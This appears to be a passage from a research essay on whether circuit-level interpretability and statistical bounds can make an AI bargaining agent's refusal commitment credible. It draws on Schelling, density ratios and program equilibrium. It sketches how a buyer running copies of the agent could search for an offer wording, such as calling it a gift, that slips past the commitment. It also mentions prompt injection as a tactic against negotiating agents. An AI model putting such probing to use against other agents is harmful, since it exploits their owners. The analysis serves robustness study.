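Researchers can write low offers themselves, and would need to in order to find the circuit. But these offers reflect their guesses about how someone would challenge the threat, so components that respond only to other challenges may stay inactive.

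### When the other side chooses the situation

Schelling describes several ways to escape an opponent's commitment without confronting it. One is to broaden the negotiation. If a union has committed to a wage, the employer can offer benefits that have no clear value in wages. Another is to argue that the commitment means something else, for example by showing that "productivity" is ambiguous. Against the agent, a buyer might offer 35 plus a discount on the next order, or describe the 35 as a deposit.

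Some tactics are specific to AI agents. The benchmark *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that bargain for their users, and its tactics include deception and prompt injection (hiding instructions to the agent in the material it reads). An opponent may use any of these methods because they present the agent with situations unlike the offers used to test it.

Average performance is therefore the wrong measure, because the access that makes the threat believable may also let a buyer find a way to defeat it. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts a low offer in one situation out of 1,000. It is very reliable against buyers who don't know which situation that is. But a buyer who can run a copy of the agent on 3,000 randomly varied low offers has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it accepts, and can then use that offer every time.

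Bargaining also often lacks the kind of correct answer that Huang and colleagues relied on. In Schelling's example, both sides do better with any price between the two limits than with no sale, and no single price is the right one.

If an agent has committed to accepting no less than 40, accepting 35 breaks the commitment. Whether accepting 35 plus a discount also breaks it depends on what the discount is worth to the agent's owner. Two observers could disagree about this, and the researchers testing the circuit would not know which output to count as a failure.

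### A bound for refusing less than 40

In an invented example, researchers draw 1,000 offers below 40 at random from a large collection of bargaining situations, and the agent refuses every one. If its true failure rate on such offers in that collection is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%.

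This bound applies to further offers from the same collection, as does the percentile bound that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate for circuits. To extend it, the researchers need to know how much more common each kind of situation will be in use than in testing. This is the density ratio, the probability of a situation in use divided by its probability in testing. Suppose the ratio is never more than 50. Then:

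failure rate in use ≤ 50 × failure rate in testing ≤ 50 × 0.3% = 15%

This holds because each kind of situation in which the agent fails is at most 50 times as common in use as in the collection. The worst case can occur if, for example, the agent fails only when the buyer describes the offer as a gift. If such offers make up 0.3% of the collection, 1,000 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing them all. If they make up 15% of offers in use, the agent fails 15% of the time. To lower the bound to 1% with the same ratio, the researchers would need about 15,000 tests without a failure.

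If the agent failed 15% of the time by accepting a low offer, its threat to reject such offers would still be fairly effective against a buyer who doesn't know when it fails. Offering 40 leaves the buyer 60. Offering 1 leaves the buyer 99 if the agent accepts, but a 15% chance of that is worth only about 15 on average. The low offer is better on average only if the agent accepts it more than about 61% of the time. However, a buyer who has discovered the gift wording can use it in every bargain and keep 99.

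If a new situation could not have occurred in testing, the ratio has no upper limit and the calculation gives no bound. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that when the tested distribution doesn't cover the new one, researchers can't consistently estimate the new error rate without further assumptions. If they somehow knew that only 2% of the situations in use had no counterpart in testing, and that the ratio was at most 50 for the rest, they could assume the worst about the 2% and get a bound of 17%. But if an opponent always chooses situations with no counterpart in testing, that share is 100%.

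The ratio of 50 is hard to justify, because nobody can sample future offers. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on knowing the ratios. Its method certifies that a system answers at least a chosen share of new questions and that at most a chosen share of its answers are wrong, but only if the data support both claims.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued 583 certificates when it had the exact ratios and only eight when it estimated them. None of the certificates was wrong. The method issued no certificate for a question-answering system that was moved from one collection of questions, SQuAD, to another, NewsQA.

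A circuit could show that a new situation is less new than it appears. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that density ratios can be too pessimistic when old and new cases look entirely different but share a deeper structure. Suppose the tests included "30 of 100" but never "three tenths of the proceeds". If the network turns both offers into the same internal state before choosing, and nothing else in the text affects the choice, the buyer can treat the second offer as already tested.

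This is the strongest case for inspecting the circuit as well as the agent's behaviour, but it depends on evidence that the network handles the new wording in this way. Yao and colleagues found some evidence of this kind for grammar, where their circuit still influenced verbs in Wikipedia sentences. Nobody has shown the same for a circuit behind a bargaining commitment.

### Monitoring, simulation and narrower commitments

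Measuring the circuit's engagement when the situation arises might prevent some bad deals, because the owner could stop the negotiation if engagement was low. But the buyer has to decide whether to rely on the commitment before then, and so still needs to know in advance whether the circuit will be engaged.

The owner could instead make the commitment apply only when the circuit is engaged. That creates what Schelling calls an "out", which weakens the commitment. A buyer who wanted to avoid the threat would look for wording that left the circuit inactive.

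Another reply is that a buyer who can describe the new situation can run the agent on it. Duclaux and colleagues treat a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what a program does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its action. It suggests that simulation can help establish trust where cooperation depends on trust, though its effects can differ in other games. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the buyer needs many runs to estimate how often it will refuse.

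If the agent also simulates the buyer's agent, each simulation starts another, possibly without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating anything and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If it skips the simulation 5% of the time, a chain between two such programs contains 20 runs on average. With three players, if each program simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't skip, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses this problem.

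The circuit is most useful for deciding what to simulate. A buyer who can simulate a situation gets better evidence from the agent's own output than from the circuit's, and can't run either on a situation nobody can describe. Wang and colleagues used their account of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to choose sentences on which GPT-2 small would do worse. Similarly, if the agent's refusal circuit seems to compare a number in the offer with 40, the buyer could try offers with no number, with two numbers or in another currency, because the proposed explanation suggests that the commitment might fail in those cases.

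The owner could also restrict the commitment to the kinds of situation that researchers have tested. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) concludes that verifiable evidence can distinguish real restraint by a pricing agent from cheap talk, but "only inside a clearly defined boundary". If the commitment is a threat and the agent is free to concede outside that boundary, the buyer has a reason to move the negotiation there.

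Schelling's discussion of restricted agendas suggests a better rule. If negotiators are authorized to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, an opponent can't gain anything by threatening to raise some other tariff. An agent that declines every offer outside the tested kinds would have similar protection, but it would also lose good deals. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a certificate can be perfectly safe but useless if the system answers almost nothing.

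The narrowest version doesn't need a circuit. Suppose software passes the agent only whole-number offers from 0 to 100. Only 40 of these are below 40, so the buyer can test them all, or the software can reject them without consulting the network. This works only for bargains that fit such a format. If the agent has to interpret ordinary language, it must judge whether an offer of "35 and a discount" falls within the boundary, and somebody has to test that judgment too.
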